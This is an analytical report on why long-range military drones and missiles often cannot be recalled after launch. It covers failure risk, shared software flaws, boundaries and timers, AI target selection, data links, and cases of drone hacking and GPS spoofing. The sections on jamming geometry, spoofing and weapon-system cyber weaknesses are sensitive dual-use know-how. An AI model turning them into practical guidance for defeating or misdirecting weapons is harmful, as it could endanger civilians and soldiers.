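The missile in the model closely resembles the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which flew several hundred kilometres at a little under the speed of sound before it began its search. According to *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, it used its own radar and also scanned for the enemy ship's radar signals.

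The search area might have contained few other ships in the open Atlantic during a war with the Soviet Union, but it could have contained dozens near a busy port. The missile's radar could detect a large ship, but a radar echo doesn't reliably distinguish a cruiser from a merchant ship of similar size.

The US Navy withdrew the missile in 1994 and converted it to a land-attack version, according to Seaforces Online's *rgm-109 tomahawk ugm tlam*. The Navy's reasons are hard to establish. One possible explanation is that the missile could fly much farther than the launching ship could see, so the crew depended on aircraft, submarines or satellites for the target's position. That position could be out of date before launch, and the crew could not correct it afterwards. Another is that the Soviet surface fleet was no longer the main threat by 1994, while the Gulf War had shown how useful a land-attack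 Tomahawk could be.

The conversion fits the second explanation, since the Navy kept the missiles and gave them a different job. A later plan gives some support to the first. *BGM-109 Tomahawk Block IV* reports that in June 2012 the Navy announced plans to develop a new anti-ship Tomahawk with extra sensors, software for matching targets, and a radio. These additions would help when the target's position was old or uncertain. But the Block IV Tomahawk already had a satellite link, so the radio may just reflect what was normal by 2012. The case shows that finding the right ship at long range is difficult, but it is weak evidence that the Navy rejected the old missile because nobody could recall it.

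### Damage before anyone can correct a failure

Scharre's account of operational risk explains why these differences matter even when a weapon is reliable. He defines a failure as any behaviour that differs from what the operator intended, including behaviour caused by a software bug, a misunderstood control or an unusual landscape. The risk depends on how likely a failure is and how much damage it does before people can correct it or the weapon stops operating.

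Scharre calls the damage a weapon could do before a failure is corrected its *damage potential*. It depends on the warhead, the kind of target, how fast the weapon can attack, how many shots it carries, how far it can travel and how long the failure lasts before it is corrected. A human supervisor may not prevent the first mistake but can stop the weapon from repeating it. Scharre therefore treats the supervisor as a fail-safe, which limits the harm when another part of the system has failed.

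When a weapon destroys itself on its first target, the people using it can often correct a fault only by launching no more. The longer the flight, the more weapons they have already launched when they discover the fault. Suppose a unit launches ten weapons an hour and discovers a fault only when the first one hits a wrong target. If the flight takes half an hour, the unit has launched five weapons by then. If it takes two and a half hours, it has launched 25. The unit could still stop most of those 25 if it could recall them, but otherwise it can only warn people near the targets, if it knows where the weapons are going.

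Scharre treats HARM as a fairly limited risk even though nobody can call it back. The loss of recall becomes a serious hazard when the weapon has enough time and freedom of movement to do something its operators didn't expect, or when they have launched many weapons before seeing what the first one does.

Scharre also doubts that testing can remove the problem. He cites estimates that ordinary software contains 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, and that rigorous testing can reduce this to between 0.1 and 0.5. At the lower rates, a system with 20 million lines, about the size of the software for the F-35 fighter, would still contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors, though most would be harmless. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, Hall (2017), who worked on autonomy for the Pentagon's Joint Staff, similarly says that operational risk rises with complexity and that operators find it increasingly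 hard to predict how a system will perform against an enemy who adapts. But he argues that rigorous reviews and testing can make such weapons trustworthy enough to use.

Scharre uses the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant to show how long a correction can take. Several automatic safety systems and the operators all reacted within 13 seconds, but the operators took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a valve was stuck open, which is nearly as long as the whole flight of the drone in the model. The comparison is imperfect because the operators had to understand the fault before they could cool the reactor and make it safe, while people can send a weapon somewhere harmless without knowing what is wrong with it. That is part of why recall is valuable.

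### One flaw in a hundred weapons

Flight time matters even more when many weapons have the same defect. If 100 weapons each have a 1% chance of attacking the wrong target, and the failures are independent, one weapon fails on average. The chance that none fails is 37%, and the chance that ten or more fail is less than one in ten million.

Now suppose that all 100 run the same software and meet the same conditions, and that there is a 1% chance those conditions trigger a flaw in it. The average is still one failure per 100 weapons, but 99 times out of 100 nothing goes wrong, and the other time every weapon attacks a wrong target. An army can plan for a few scattered mistakes, but a hundred mistaken strikes in one evening could destroy a friendly unit or bring another country into the war.

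Scharre gives an example of a shared flaw in aircraft with pilots on board. Eight F-22 fighters were crossing the Pacific on their first deployment there when their onboard computers shut down at the international date line. Testing had not revealed the problem. All eight were affected because they had the same software and crossed the same line, whereas a mechanical fault might have affected only one.

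He argues that people provide some protection against failures of this kind because they differ, and thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake in the same way. That is true of slips and misreadings, which makes human error less uniform than a software flaw. But people also share beliefs, so their errors aren't independent. The team that followed the white Corolla in Kabul shared one wrong interpretation for eight hours, and planners who use the same faulty map will choose the same wrong building.

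Identical weapons may also fail separately, since a flaw that appears only in snow won't affect copies flying over desert. The danger is greatest when a commander launches many copies at once into the same weather against the same kind of target, which is how armed forces tend to use cheap drones.

Recall is much more useful when drones share a flaw than when their flaws are independent. Suppose 100 drones are due to arrive one after another, and one of the first five hits a wrong target. If the flaws are independent, the other 95 will probably make about one more mistake, and recalling them all would cancel about 94 sound attacks to prevent it. If the flaw is shared, the other drones may repeat the mistake, and recall could prevent up to 95 more. The person in charge may not know at first which kind of flaw it is. A long flight allows time to find out, but that person can recall the drones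 only if the link to them still works.

A withdrawn order causes a different kind of shared failure. If a ceasefire takes effect while 100 drones are in the air on a single order, all 100 attacks become wrong at once. Better sensors don't reduce this risk, because it doesn't depend on how well the drones work.

Drones that use the same image-recognition model share its flaws, and an enemy could trigger one of those flaws on purpose. The Swedish company Scaleout Systems develops small AI models that let drones recognise targets with onboard computers. Its chief executive, Andreas Hellander, says that a model trained in a desert won't work well in a city, as TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems* reports. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) adds that arctic conditions, camouflage and new kinds of target will degrade a model over time. The company's solution is to retrain the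 model with data from the field and send the new version to whole swarms without manual intervention. This could repair a shared flaw within hours, but a bad update would spread just as quickly, and a drone that is out of contact would keep the old version until it landed or struck.

### Boundaries, timers and self-deactivation

If people can't stop a weapon in flight, they can set limits before launch. They can program it to attack only inside a boundary on a map and only until a set time. They can also make it *self-deactivate*, which means disarming its own warhead when it reaches a limit or runs low on fuel. Some proposed rules would require limits on time and area for weapons that choose their own targets.

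A boundary reduces the area the drone has to search. In the model, the drone searches a circle of 17,700 square kilometres that contains 17.7 other ships. If its operators restrict it to 5,000 square kilometres, only five other ships are inside the boundary. But if the enemy ship is equally likely to be anywhere in the circle, the chance that it is inside the boundary falls to 28%. Tightening the boundary therefore makes the drone less likely to attack the wrong ship but more likely to be wasted.

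Boundaries work best when the people they protect are in known places. Planners can exclude a port, a hospital or a shipping lane with some confidence, but not a fishing boat that sails into the area after launch. The size of a safe area also depends heavily on what the weapon looks for. The search box planned for LOCAAS, the cancelled American weapon, covered about 160 square kilometres. That box would hold 0.16 wrong targets on average at the density in the ship model, but 160 if there were one truck per square kilometre.

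A limit on flight time removes only part of the risk, because much of the flight may be over before the search begins. The drone in the model takes two and a half hours to reach its search area, so a three-hour limit leaves half an hour to search, while a limit of four and a half hours leaves two hours. The shorter limit reduces the chance that the order is withdrawn during the flight from 8.6% to 5.8%. A timer works much better when people know the deadline in advance. If a ceasefire begins at 3 p.m., a weapon programmed not to attack after 2:45 won't violate it, even if strong headwinds delay the flight. But if the two sides agree at 1 p.m. to an immediate ceasefire, the same weapon could still attack until 2:45.

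Self-deactivation mainly reduces the danger from a munition that has failed to find a target. Brookings compares loitering munitions to airborne mines because both are explosives placed in an area that react to whatever their sensors detect. A landmine can remain dangerous for decades, but a loitering munition can fly only until its fuel runs out. If the warhead also disarms, a munition that finds no target is less likely to kill someone where it comes down. It can still do damage when it falls, and the disarmed explosive has to be cleared.

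All these limits depend on equipment that can fail. A weapon that miscalculates its position can cross the boundary without detecting it. If one program both chooses targets and enforces the limits, one flaw might make both functions fail in every weapon that runs it. A separate clock that can cut power to the fuse would be a better safeguard because it doesn't depend on the targeting software.

Limits have an advantage over recall because they need no link. An enemy can jam an order to stop, but jamming a radio doesn't affect a clock inside the weapon. Limits also don't require anyone to notice a problem in the last few seconds. But people can set them using only what they knew or guessed before launch. A well-chosen boundary can provide much of the protection that recall would against hitting the wrong ship, but it can't make a weapon respond to unexpected news.

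### The Swedish drone test

A January test in Sweden that drew attention in September 2026 shows how such limits look in practice. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes the flight, which used a prototype of a cheap loitering munition from BAE Systems Bofors and AI from Scaleout. The headline refers to a "human-drawn map", while the article describes people setting the mission's parameters. So people limited what the drone could do, but how they drew the search area is less clear.

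Within those limits, the drone searched for vehicles, worked out their positions and ranked them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, it put an armoured engineering vehicle first, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission less than 320. A pilot stood by to take control if necessary.

The test therefore shows that a cheap drone can choose a target within limits that people have set. It provides little evidence about whether those limits can replace recall. Amir reports that the link stayed up throughout, so the pilot could have intervened, though the drone didn't need help. The flight was also short, much closer in duration to a HARM shot than to a Harpy search. After 320 seconds, a vehicle moving at 30 km/h could be anywhere in about 22 square kilometres, compared with 17,700 for the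 ship in the model.

Scaleout describes how this kind of target selection works in its account of an arctic demonstration, which Tom's Hardware treats as a separate flight with a different airframe. The software scores each detected object and continually updates the ranking. If a higher-priority target comes into view, the drone can switch to it without asking an operator. If it loses sight of its target, it flies to the last known position and looks again.

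That flexibility makes the map boundary more important, because planners who approve an area and a list of priorities accept that the weapon may attack anything there that the software ranks first. A ranking always has a top entry, even if every candidate is a poor match, so the software also needs a minimum score for attacking.

Scaleout says its demonstration included heavy fog that challenged its detection models, and that its estimates of target positions were accurate to within one or two metres. That accuracy measures how well the drone locates an object, not whether it has chosen the right one. A test of whether boundaries can replace recall would have to run for hours, with civilian vehicles inside the area at launch and others driving in later, and count how often the drone chose a civilian vehicle.

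## Why do armed forces build long-range weapons they cannot recall?

Boundaries and timers can replace only part of what recall does. A data link would provide much of the rest, but armed forces leave it out of many long-range weapons. Enemies can jam the link, ordinary radio doesn't reach far past the horizon, transmissions reveal where the weapon and its operators are, and the equipment adds to the cost of a weapon that can be used only once.

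### What goes wrong with a long-range link

*Jamming* means drowning out a radio or navigation signal so that the receiver can't use it. A jammer near the target has an advantage over a distant operator because a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels. If an operator's transmitter is 40 kilometres from a drone, and a jammer of equal power is beside the target, one kilometre from the drone, the jammer's signal is 1,600 times as strong as the operator's when it reaches the drone. Directional antennas and radios that hop between frequencies offset some of this advantage, but the link still tends to fail as the drone nears a defended target, when the operator most needs it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) ranked electronic warfare, which includes jamming, as the most effective way to stop drones in Ukraine.

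Most drone radios also need a nearly straight path to the aircraft, which the curve of the Earth eventually blocks. If two antennas stand *h*₁ and *h*₂ metres above flat ground, a signal can pass between them over about 4.1 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂) kilometres. A ground station with a 10-metre mast can therefore reach a drone flying at 100 metres from about 54 kilometres away. If the drone climbs to 1,000 metres, the range grows to about 143 kilometres, but enemy radar can also detect it from farther away. A relay aircraft at 3,000 metres could reach the low-flying drone from about 266 kilometres, unless the enemy shoots the relay down. Satellites avoid this limit because they pass overhead.

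Both sides in Ukraine fly small drones that unspool a fibre-optic cable behind them, which is immune to radio jamming. Responsible Statecraft, a foreign-policy magazine, argues that an army advancing over hundreds of miles couldn't sensibly launch thousands of drones that each trail 30 miles of cable. Cable is not feasible for a drone that flies 1,000 kilometres.

An enemy can also locate anything that transmits by comparing how the signal arrives at several receivers. In Ukraine, according to CNAS, each side has used tracking software to find and attack the other's drone operators. A soldier flying a small drone from near the front therefore risks his life by transmitting. Operators of a long-range drone may be hundreds of kilometres from the fighting, so their main worry is that air defences will use the drone's video signal to find it.

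Finally, a link costs money, because it needs a modem, an antenna, usually a camera, and people to use them. If the hardware adds $5,000 to a $35,000 drone, a buyer with $280,000 gets seven drones instead of eight. A buyer who plans to send more drones than the defender can shoot down may find an extra drone more useful than the ability to stop the others after launch.

### The Shahed-136 and the FP-1

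The basic Shahed-136 has no data link. Before launch, its crew enters the target's coordinates and a route. A booster rocket launches the drone, and a small piston engine then drives it at about 180 km/h. It navigates by satellite, and when the signal drops out, an inertial unit tracks its movement by measuring acceleration and rotation. When the drone reaches the coordinates, it dives. It has no camera or seeker, so it will hit whatever is there.

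A Shahed-type drone costs an estimated $20,000 to $50,000, while a Russian Kalibr cruise missile may cost more than $1 million. Estimates of the drone's range run from about 1,000 to 2,500 kilometres, and even the shortest of these distances takes more than five hours to fly. According to CSIS, Russia used about 5,300 Shahed-type drones and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles in its air campaign against Ukrainian cities in October 2025.

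Ukraine's FP-1, in service since 2024, uses the same combination of satellite and inertial navigation. It carries a 60 to 120 kilogram warhead and has a stated range of 1,600 kilometres. The chief executive of its manufacturer, Fire Point, puts its price at $55,000 to $75,000. On 6 July 2026, Ukrainian drones hit the Omsk refinery after flying more than 2,500 kilometres. Reports identified them as FP-1s. If so, either Fire Point had modified them or the stated range is out of date. At the Shahed's speed, that flight would take about 14 hours.

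These drones can be jammed even without a data link, because satellite navigation also depends on a weak radio signal. If a jammer drowns it out, the drone has to rely on its inertial unit, whose small errors build up. An accelerometer that reads too high by one ten-thousandth of normal gravity would put the drone nearly 180 metres off after ten minutes, enough to miss a transformer, though perhaps not a refinery. Better antennas and software can resist some jamming, and the FP-1 has equipment to do this.

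The designers of both drones therefore included satellite navigation but left out a radio link for recalling the drone, although both rely on vulnerable signals. Satellite navigation is free, works almost everywhere and doesn't require the drone to transmit. These drones often couldn't find their targets without it, but they can hit fixed coordinates just as well without a recall link.

### Onboard vision for the last stretch

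Coordinates aren't enough to hit a moving target. One solution is for an operator to mark a vehicle on live video so that software can finish the attack if the link fails. The software follows the vehicle's image from frame to frame and steers toward it. Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), by the weapons specialist Amy McAuliffe, describes a Ukrainian module that guides a drone over the final 500 metres, which takes 18 seconds at 100 km/h. In November 2025, a small Ukrainian drone lost its link and still hit the target its operator had already selected, probably a Russian tank.

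In an attack like that, people lose the ability to recall the weapon only for the last few seconds, when they would have had little time to use it anyway. Some of Russia's Geran drones, its versions of the Shahed, now carry a seeker that works similarly once an operator has chosen the target.

The arrangement is less reassuring when the operator chooses a place and the software chooses what to hit there. In July 2026, according to Salon, Russian operators selected a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia as the target area, and software on the drone picked the exact aim point. The strike killed three civilians. An abort command might have saved them, but only if someone had wanted to use it, and the operators had chosen the petrol station deliberately.

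### The V2U and other drones said to choose targets

Ukrainian intelligence says the V2U drone finds and selects its own targets. Ukrainian analysts took apart recovered drones and found a small Nvidia computer for running AI software. Salon reports that versions recovered in late 2025 no longer had the external communications equipment that would suggest an operator was controlling them.

The missing radio is good evidence that nobody could recall those drones, but weaker evidence about who chose the targets. A drone without a radio could carry a picture of one building and search for it, or it could attack any truck it recognised. Only its software and mission files, or a series of observed attacks, could show which. The account also comes from one side in the war. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, said that autonomous drones still fall short of their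 promise, according to Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy*.

Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, made a similar claim in July 2026, saying that a Ukrainian drone with no radio connection had chosen its own targets in occupied Crimea. He didn't say when this happened, and said Ukraine hadn't mass-produced the drone. Other reports describe fully autonomous Ukrainian quadcopters killing Russian soldiers near Bakhmut about two years ago, but Salon notes that people may have programmed those attacks in advance.

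The Kargu-2 in Libya is the best-known case and one of the least certain. In 2021, a United Nations panel wrote that the programming of such weapons allowed them to attack without a data connection, a capability it called "fire, forget and find". The panel didn't show that a Kargu-2 had chosen a target by itself in any particular attack, or say that one had killed anybody.

The chief executive of the manufacturer, STM, said that the drone can't select and attack a target unless an operator presses a button. The two accounts may be compatible, because an operator could approve a target and the drone could then finish the attack without a link, as Ukraine's 500-metre module does. The Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter that flies for about half an hour and stays within a few kilometres of its operator, so its users would want it to work without a link because of jamming, not distance.

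### How much does onboard guidance improve hit rates?

Nearly all published figures come from manufacturers or warring parties. A common Ukrainian claim is that onboard guidance raises a small drone's hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. If that's right, a unit that used to need five to ten drones for each hit now needs fewer than two. The claim doesn't seem to be based on an independent trial, and the two rates may not be comparable, since the units that get the new drones first may also have better pilots.

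A made-up example shows that such a large gain is at least possible. Suppose a pilot hits the target 80% of the time when the link holds, but jamming cuts the link near the target in three attacks out of four, so the overall hit rate is 20%. If onboard guidance takes over whenever the link fails and hits 70% of the time, the overall rate rises to about 73%. But if jamming cuts the link in only one attack out of ten, the same guidance raises the rate only from 72% to 79%. A claim of a large gain may therefore be true for a heavily jammed part of the front but badly wrong elsewhere.

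None of this applies to a Shahed flying to fixed coordinates, which has no control link to lose. Interference with its satellite navigation can still throw it off course. Ukraine's air force regularly lists many Russian drones as jammed or lost rather than shot down. These figures also come from a belligerent, and they include decoys, so they don't give the hit rate of armed drones.

McAuliffe says there is no reliable estimate of how many drones with autonomous guidance are in use. They appear to be a small share of the millions that both sides have deployed.

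### Russia and the United States add links

At the same time, Russia has been putting links on drones designed to work without them. TWZ's *American Shahed-136 Clones Sent To Middle East Have Satellite Datalinks, Swarming Capabilities* describes two methods. Line-of-sight radio gives a pilot control but keeps the Shahed much closer to its launch point. Cellular modems give patchy control far deeper inside Ukraine, because the drone connects to mobile-phone towers along its route. Ukrainian specialists have also reported mesh radios, which pass signals from one drone to the next. With a camera and a link, operators can hunt moving targets. The first victims included the mobile teams that shoot down drones, according to a Ukrainian media report that TWZ cites.

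The United States copied the Shahed to make LUCAS, the Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System, and has given some of these drones a better communications link. The Arizona company SpektreWorks builds them for about $35,000 each. US Central Command confirmed that American forces first used LUCAS in combat on 28 February 2026, in strikes on Iran (Defense News, *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone in Iran*, 2026).

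Pentagon photographs from November 2025 show two versions of the drone. One looks like a basic Shahed for fixed targets, and the other has a camera on its nose and a small satellite terminal on its back. TWZ says the terminal would let operators control the drone at great distances after launch and attack moving targets. The simpler drones could carry cheap line-of-sight radios and connect to the one with the terminal as a hub. Operators could monitor and change a whole group's attack while paying for only a few satellite terminals. But if the hub crashed, they might lose contact with every drone that depended on it.

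As with the Tomahawk, this would allow recall even without a separate abort command, because operators could send a drone somewhere harmless. Whether operators could have done so over Iran is unclear. Deccan Herald's *US debuts suicide drone in Iran after fast-tracked Pentagon procurement*, which carries a Reuters report, says developers had paired LUCAS with satellite systems from Viasat and SpaceX, but Reuters couldn't determine which connections the drones used in Iran. Analysts thought panels on the drones looked like terminals for SpaceX's Starlink network. Washington hasn't disclosed what they are, according to Kyiv Post's *US Deploys LUCAS Drone That Looks Like Copy of Iran’s Shahed-136*.

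These links differ in how far they reach and how an enemy can break them. The distances are approximate.

| Link | Reach | How an enemy can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic cable | Tens of kilometres | Cut or snag the cable |
| Line-of-sight radio | About 50 to 150 kilometres from a ground station | Jam the drone's receiver |
| Airborne relay or mesh | Hundreds of kilometres, with enough relays | Jam the relays or shoot them down |
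| Cellular modem | Wherever a mobile network has coverage | Block the SIM cards or switch off the network |
| Satellite terminal | Almost anywhere | Jam the terminal from nearby or above, or jam the satellite |

A satellite terminal has some protection against jamming because its antenna points upward and picks up little from the ground. Jamming is still possible, and there is no public test of LUCAS's link against a capable jammer. The company that runs a commercial network can also cut off a user. A cellular link is vulnerable because the defender usually controls the network. The defender could break the attacker's link by switching the network off, but its own people would lose phone service.

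### The military case for keeping a link

Schwencke (2026) argues in *For the U.S., the autonomous battlefield must have a tether* that the American preference for keeping a human on the loop is "more than a normative one". There are practical reasons for this preference, apart from any moral duty to supervise a weapon.

One drawback of weapons that cannot be recalled is that plans may change after launch. Companies developing uncrewed aircraft to fly alongside fighters say the aircraft will switch to a preset mission if they lose contact. Responsible Statecraft objects that an enemy strong enough to cut the link can probably also force the pilot to change the mission. The uncrewed aircraft would then carry out a plan that its own side had abandoned. Similarly, a one-way drone could destroy a bridge that friendly troops had captured since its launch.

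A link also makes a weapon more useful when nothing has gone wrong. If another weapon has already destroyed a drone's target, operators can send the drone to a different one. RUSI's *Views from Ukraine on Digitalised Warfare* finds that AI and automation have mattered less to Ukraine's successes than connecting its systems and data. CSIS calls the drone's tether its critical weakness but also wants software that can direct thousands of drones at once, and that software would need some way to reach a drone in flight to give it a new task.

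Those who would do without the link have a good argument that human judgement is limited in real time. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* calls real-time override "structurally fragile", because operators have the same limited information as the machine and process it more slowly, under stress. The Cipher Brief's *Autonomy on the Battlefield* adds that autonomous systems can keep up constant pressure while human operators tire. On this view, commanders should exercise their judgement before launch. Hvylya's *Petraeus reveals the real autonomous warfare problem hiding behind the drone hype* summarises a proposal by the retired American general David Petraeus and his co-author that commanders program boundaries, time limits, target criteria and abort conditions in advance.

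The criticism of override hardly applies when headquarters cancels an order while the weapon still has three hours left to fly. An abort condition written before launch helps only if its author foresaw the reason for cancelling.

### A technical limit or a choice about cost?

Recalling a drone takes a much less capable radio link than piloting it remotely. Live video might take two million bits a second, while a link that carries only a stop order could work at 100. At the same transmitter power, each bit of the slower signal has 20,000 times the energy, so a receiver can detect it through much heavier jamming. The drone would only have to receive signals, so its radio wouldn't reveal its position. One officer could stop 100 drones with a single message, without a pilot for each. The receiver would need a secure way to check that the order was genuine, because an enemy could try to send a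 fake one.

Designers would still have to decide what the drone does when it loses contact. If it abandons the attack, anyone with a strong enough jammer can defeat it, which is a good reason to let it continue, as the Spiderweb quadcopters could. But a drone that continues without contact can still accept a stop order while the link works. If jamming covers only the last 50 kilometres of a 1,000-kilometre flight at 180 km/h, people could recall the drone until about 17 minutes before impact. A Shahed crossing Ukraine may meet jammers along much of its route, so its operators would have less time to recall it.

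For technical reasons, no radio link can guarantee recall close to a well-defended target. But if a country has access to satellites, building a weapon that cannot be recalled at any point in a flight of many hours is mostly a choice. The Tomahawk Block IV, which costs well over $1 million, has had a satellite link for about two decades. LUCAS suggests that a far cheaper weapon can now have one too, though the version with the satellite terminal costs more than the basic one. A country without its own satellites or reliable access to someone else's has fewer options, and Russia's use of Ukrainian phone networks looks like an attempt to work around that.

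Leaving out the link also becomes harder to defend on cost as drones get more expensive. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May 2026 that Iran was no longer using cheap drones and that "the days of USD35,000 drones" were over (Binnie, *Iran conflict 2026*, 2026). A $5,000 link adds 14% to the price of a $35,000 drone but only 5% to that of a $100,000 drone. The Pentagon plans to mass-produce LUCAS (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War*, 2026). The number of those drones that operators can recall will depend largely on how many satellite terminals and simple radios the Pentagon buys with them.

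## Can military drones be hacked, and does removing the control link help?

A weapon needs a receiver to get an order to stop, and an enemy can send signals to the same receiver. Leaving the receiver out closes that route, which gives designers a security reason to build weapons that nobody can recall. The strength of that reason depends on what attackers have managed to do to drones. In public cases, they have watched drones' video, infected computers on the ground and given aircraft a false position. There appears to be no confirmed case of an enemy taking control of a large military drone and flying it or firing its weapons.

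### Intercepted video, 2009

In December 2008, American forces in Iraq captured a Shiite militant whose laptop held video from US Predator drones, and in July 2009 they found more such files. *Insurgents hack U.S. drones* (Gorman, Dreazen and Cole, 2009) reports that some Predators were sending video over an unprotected link. Militants recorded it with programs such as SkyGrabber, which cost as little as $25.95. Its Russian maker sold the program for downloading music, photos and video.

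The militants could apparently intercept the drones' video but do nothing more. Officials quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Iraqi Militants Tap Into UAV Video Feeds Using $25.95 COTS Software* had no evidence that anyone had compromised control of the drones, and a defence official quoted in Lawrence Journal-World's *Insurgents intercepted drone spy video feeds* had no evidence of jamming. The Journal-World places the interceptions in both Iraq and Afghanistan, but officials told the Los Angeles Times (2009) that they had evidence only for Iraq.

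Watching the video is still useful to an enemy, because someone who recognises his own house knows to leave it. A weapon without a link sends no video, so removing the link prevents this attack completely. Encryption also prevents most of it and lets the crew keep their view of the target, so the case is a better argument for encrypting the link than for removing it. Officials said they had encrypted the links in key areas after the discovery.

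### Malware at Creech, 2011

In September 2011, the US Air Force found malicious software at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where crews fly Predators and Reapers. eWeek's *U.S. Strategic Drone Fleet Infected by Stealthy Keylogger Malware* (2011), relaying a report from Wired's Danger Room blog, says the software was a *keylogger*, a program that records what people type, and that it was on several computers pilots used. The crews kept flying missions over Afghanistan.

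The Air Force disputed part of this account. In a press release, it called the program a credential stealer, which collects user names and passwords (U.S. Air Force, 2011). Staff had detected it on portable hard drives used to move information between stand-alone systems. Officials also said the infected computers supported drone operations but were separate from the flight controls, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports.

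Both sides agree that malicious software got into the ground control system, but they disagree about whether it reached the pilots' machines. The Air Force had an interest in playing down the incident, but nobody has produced evidence that the software affected a flight.

The infected systems stood alone, and people probably carried the infection between them on portable drives. Removing a weapon's control link would not rule out this kind of infection, because a Storm Shadow or a Shahed also gets its route and coordinates from a computer on the ground. An attacker who reached that computer could change the target before launch, and nobody could correct the weapon's course in flight.

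### False positions

*Spoofing* means sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as real. A drone that loses its satellite position to jamming can switch to its inertial unit, but a spoofed drone still receives a position and has to detect that it is wrong. It can compare the satellite position with the inertial unit's estimate, but that estimate also drifts, so a sudden jump is easier to detect than a gradual shift.

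The clearest demonstration took place in June 2012 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. A University of Texas team led by Todd Humphreys sent false GPS signals to a small civilian helicopter drone hovering about 600 metres away. The signals indicated that the drone was rising, so its autopilot descended to compensate. A safety pilot took manual control before it hit the ground.

The drone used the open civilian GPS signal, whose format is public. American military receivers can use encrypted signals, which are much harder to fake, so the test doesn't show that the method would work on a Reaper. The spoofing didn't affect the control link, and a safety pilot who could see the drone used that link to save it.

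In December 2011, Iran displayed a largely intact RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy American reconnaissance drone that it claimed to have spoofed. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that specialists had jammed the control link, which left the drone on autopilot, and then fed it false GPS signals so that it landed in Iran as if it were at its base in Afghanistan. American officials said the aircraft had malfunctioned. No public flight record shows how it came down. The display hid the underside, and damage there would fit either a landing at slightly the wrong height or a crash after a fault.

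Spoofing also appears to work on one-way attack drones. After one night in November 2024, Ukraine's air force reported that it had lost track of about half of 188 Russian drones, probably because of electronic warfare, and that five had flown toward Belarus. Some press reports credited spoofing, but outside observers cannot easily tell spoofing from jamming or a fault, and the figures come from one side in the war.

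In August 2025, a drone came down in a field in Estonia. The country's security service said it was probably a Ukrainian drone aimed at Russia that Russian electronic interference had pushed off course. A receiver for stop orders might not have helped. A drone that transmits nothing can't report its position, so its operators may not know it has strayed until somebody finds the wreck.

### Software and supply chains

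An attacker can also tamper with a weapon before its crew receives it, through a component, a software update or the factory's computers. In February 2025, Russian state media reported that donated video goggles for drone pilots had exploded when Russian soldiers switched them on. In July 2025, the developers of Russian software that adapts commercial DJI drones for combat said that hackers had broken into the servers that distribute it but had not altered the software. Both accounts come from the side that was attacked, and neither includes a drone hitting the wrong target.

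The broadest public evidence about weapon software comes from American tests. In *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed test reports from 2012 to 2017. Nearly all the major weapon programmes that went through operational testing in those years had flaws that could have stopped them from doing their job.

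The testers often needed little skill or time. One team of two got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. One programme had fixed only one of the 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment. Operators often did not notice the testers. When one team rebooted a system to imitate an attack, the operators did not suspect interference because the system often crashed.

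GAO withheld the names of the weapons, so the public can't tell how many were drones or missiles. The weapons were also still in development, and the manufacturers may have fixed the flaws before delivery. Some programme officials objected that testers had received more information and access than an enemy would have. Test organisations and the National Security Agency replied that enemies don't face the limits on time and money that testers do. One test team had only 41 hours with a system, while Defense Department officials told GAO that a determined enemy could spend months or years on one. The officials' objection is reasonable for some of the tests, but it doesn't apply to the default passwords that several programmes had kept from commercial products, because anyone could look those up on the internet.

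Several officials also believed that their weapons were safer because they had no direct internet connection. GAO pointed out that attackers could also get in through radio and radar receivers. A weapon without a control link usually still has a satellite-navigation receiver and may have a radar seeker.

Later reports are less dramatic but still describe problems. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, reported for fiscal year 2022 that the department's cyber defences were still falling behind the offensive abilities of potential adversaries. GAO's latest *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that fewer of the largest programmes had completed key cyber assessments before the relevant milestone than in the previous year. It tracks whether programmes carry out these assessments on time, and doesn't repeat the 2018 analysis of what testers found.

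The same review covers 23 programmes on a faster track that is supposed to finish within five years. Of the 19 counted for cybersecurity, only four (21%) had completed the recommended assessments, or planned to, before moving to the next stage. A year earlier it was three out of 12 (25%), but the numbers are too small for the drop to mean much. Some programmes plan to test later, when flaws are harder to fix.

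DOT&E, the office that checks this work, has also shrunk, and GAO found in June 2026 that staff reductions since May 2025 limit how deeply and widely it can oversee weapons. The annual assessment concentrates on the Pentagon's costliest programmes. It includes individual reviews of the MQ-4C Triton, a large naval reconnaissance drone, and of several missiles, but not of LUCAS. Cheap drones may therefore receive less outside scrutiny even though forces buy them in much larger numbers.

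### HACMS: a helicopter with intruders aboard

The best evidence that a drone can withstand an intruder comes from HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a programme of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. Its researchers used *formal verification*, a mathematical proof that software does what its specification requires. Unlike testing, which checks only a sample of inputs, a proof covers every input the specification allows.

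The design centred on seL4, a verified *microkernel*. A microkernel is the small innermost part of an operating system that controls which programs can communicate. The engineers divided the aircraft's software into compartments and used seL4 to keep them apart. If someone breaks into the camera's software, seL4 should confine the intruder there.

*DARPA's HACMS Program* (Fisher) explains that the researchers first developed their tools on a quadcopter whose design was open to everyone on the project. Engineers then applied the tools to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. Professional testers attacked both aircraft. According to DARPA (2025), they could take over the systems remotely at the start of the programme.

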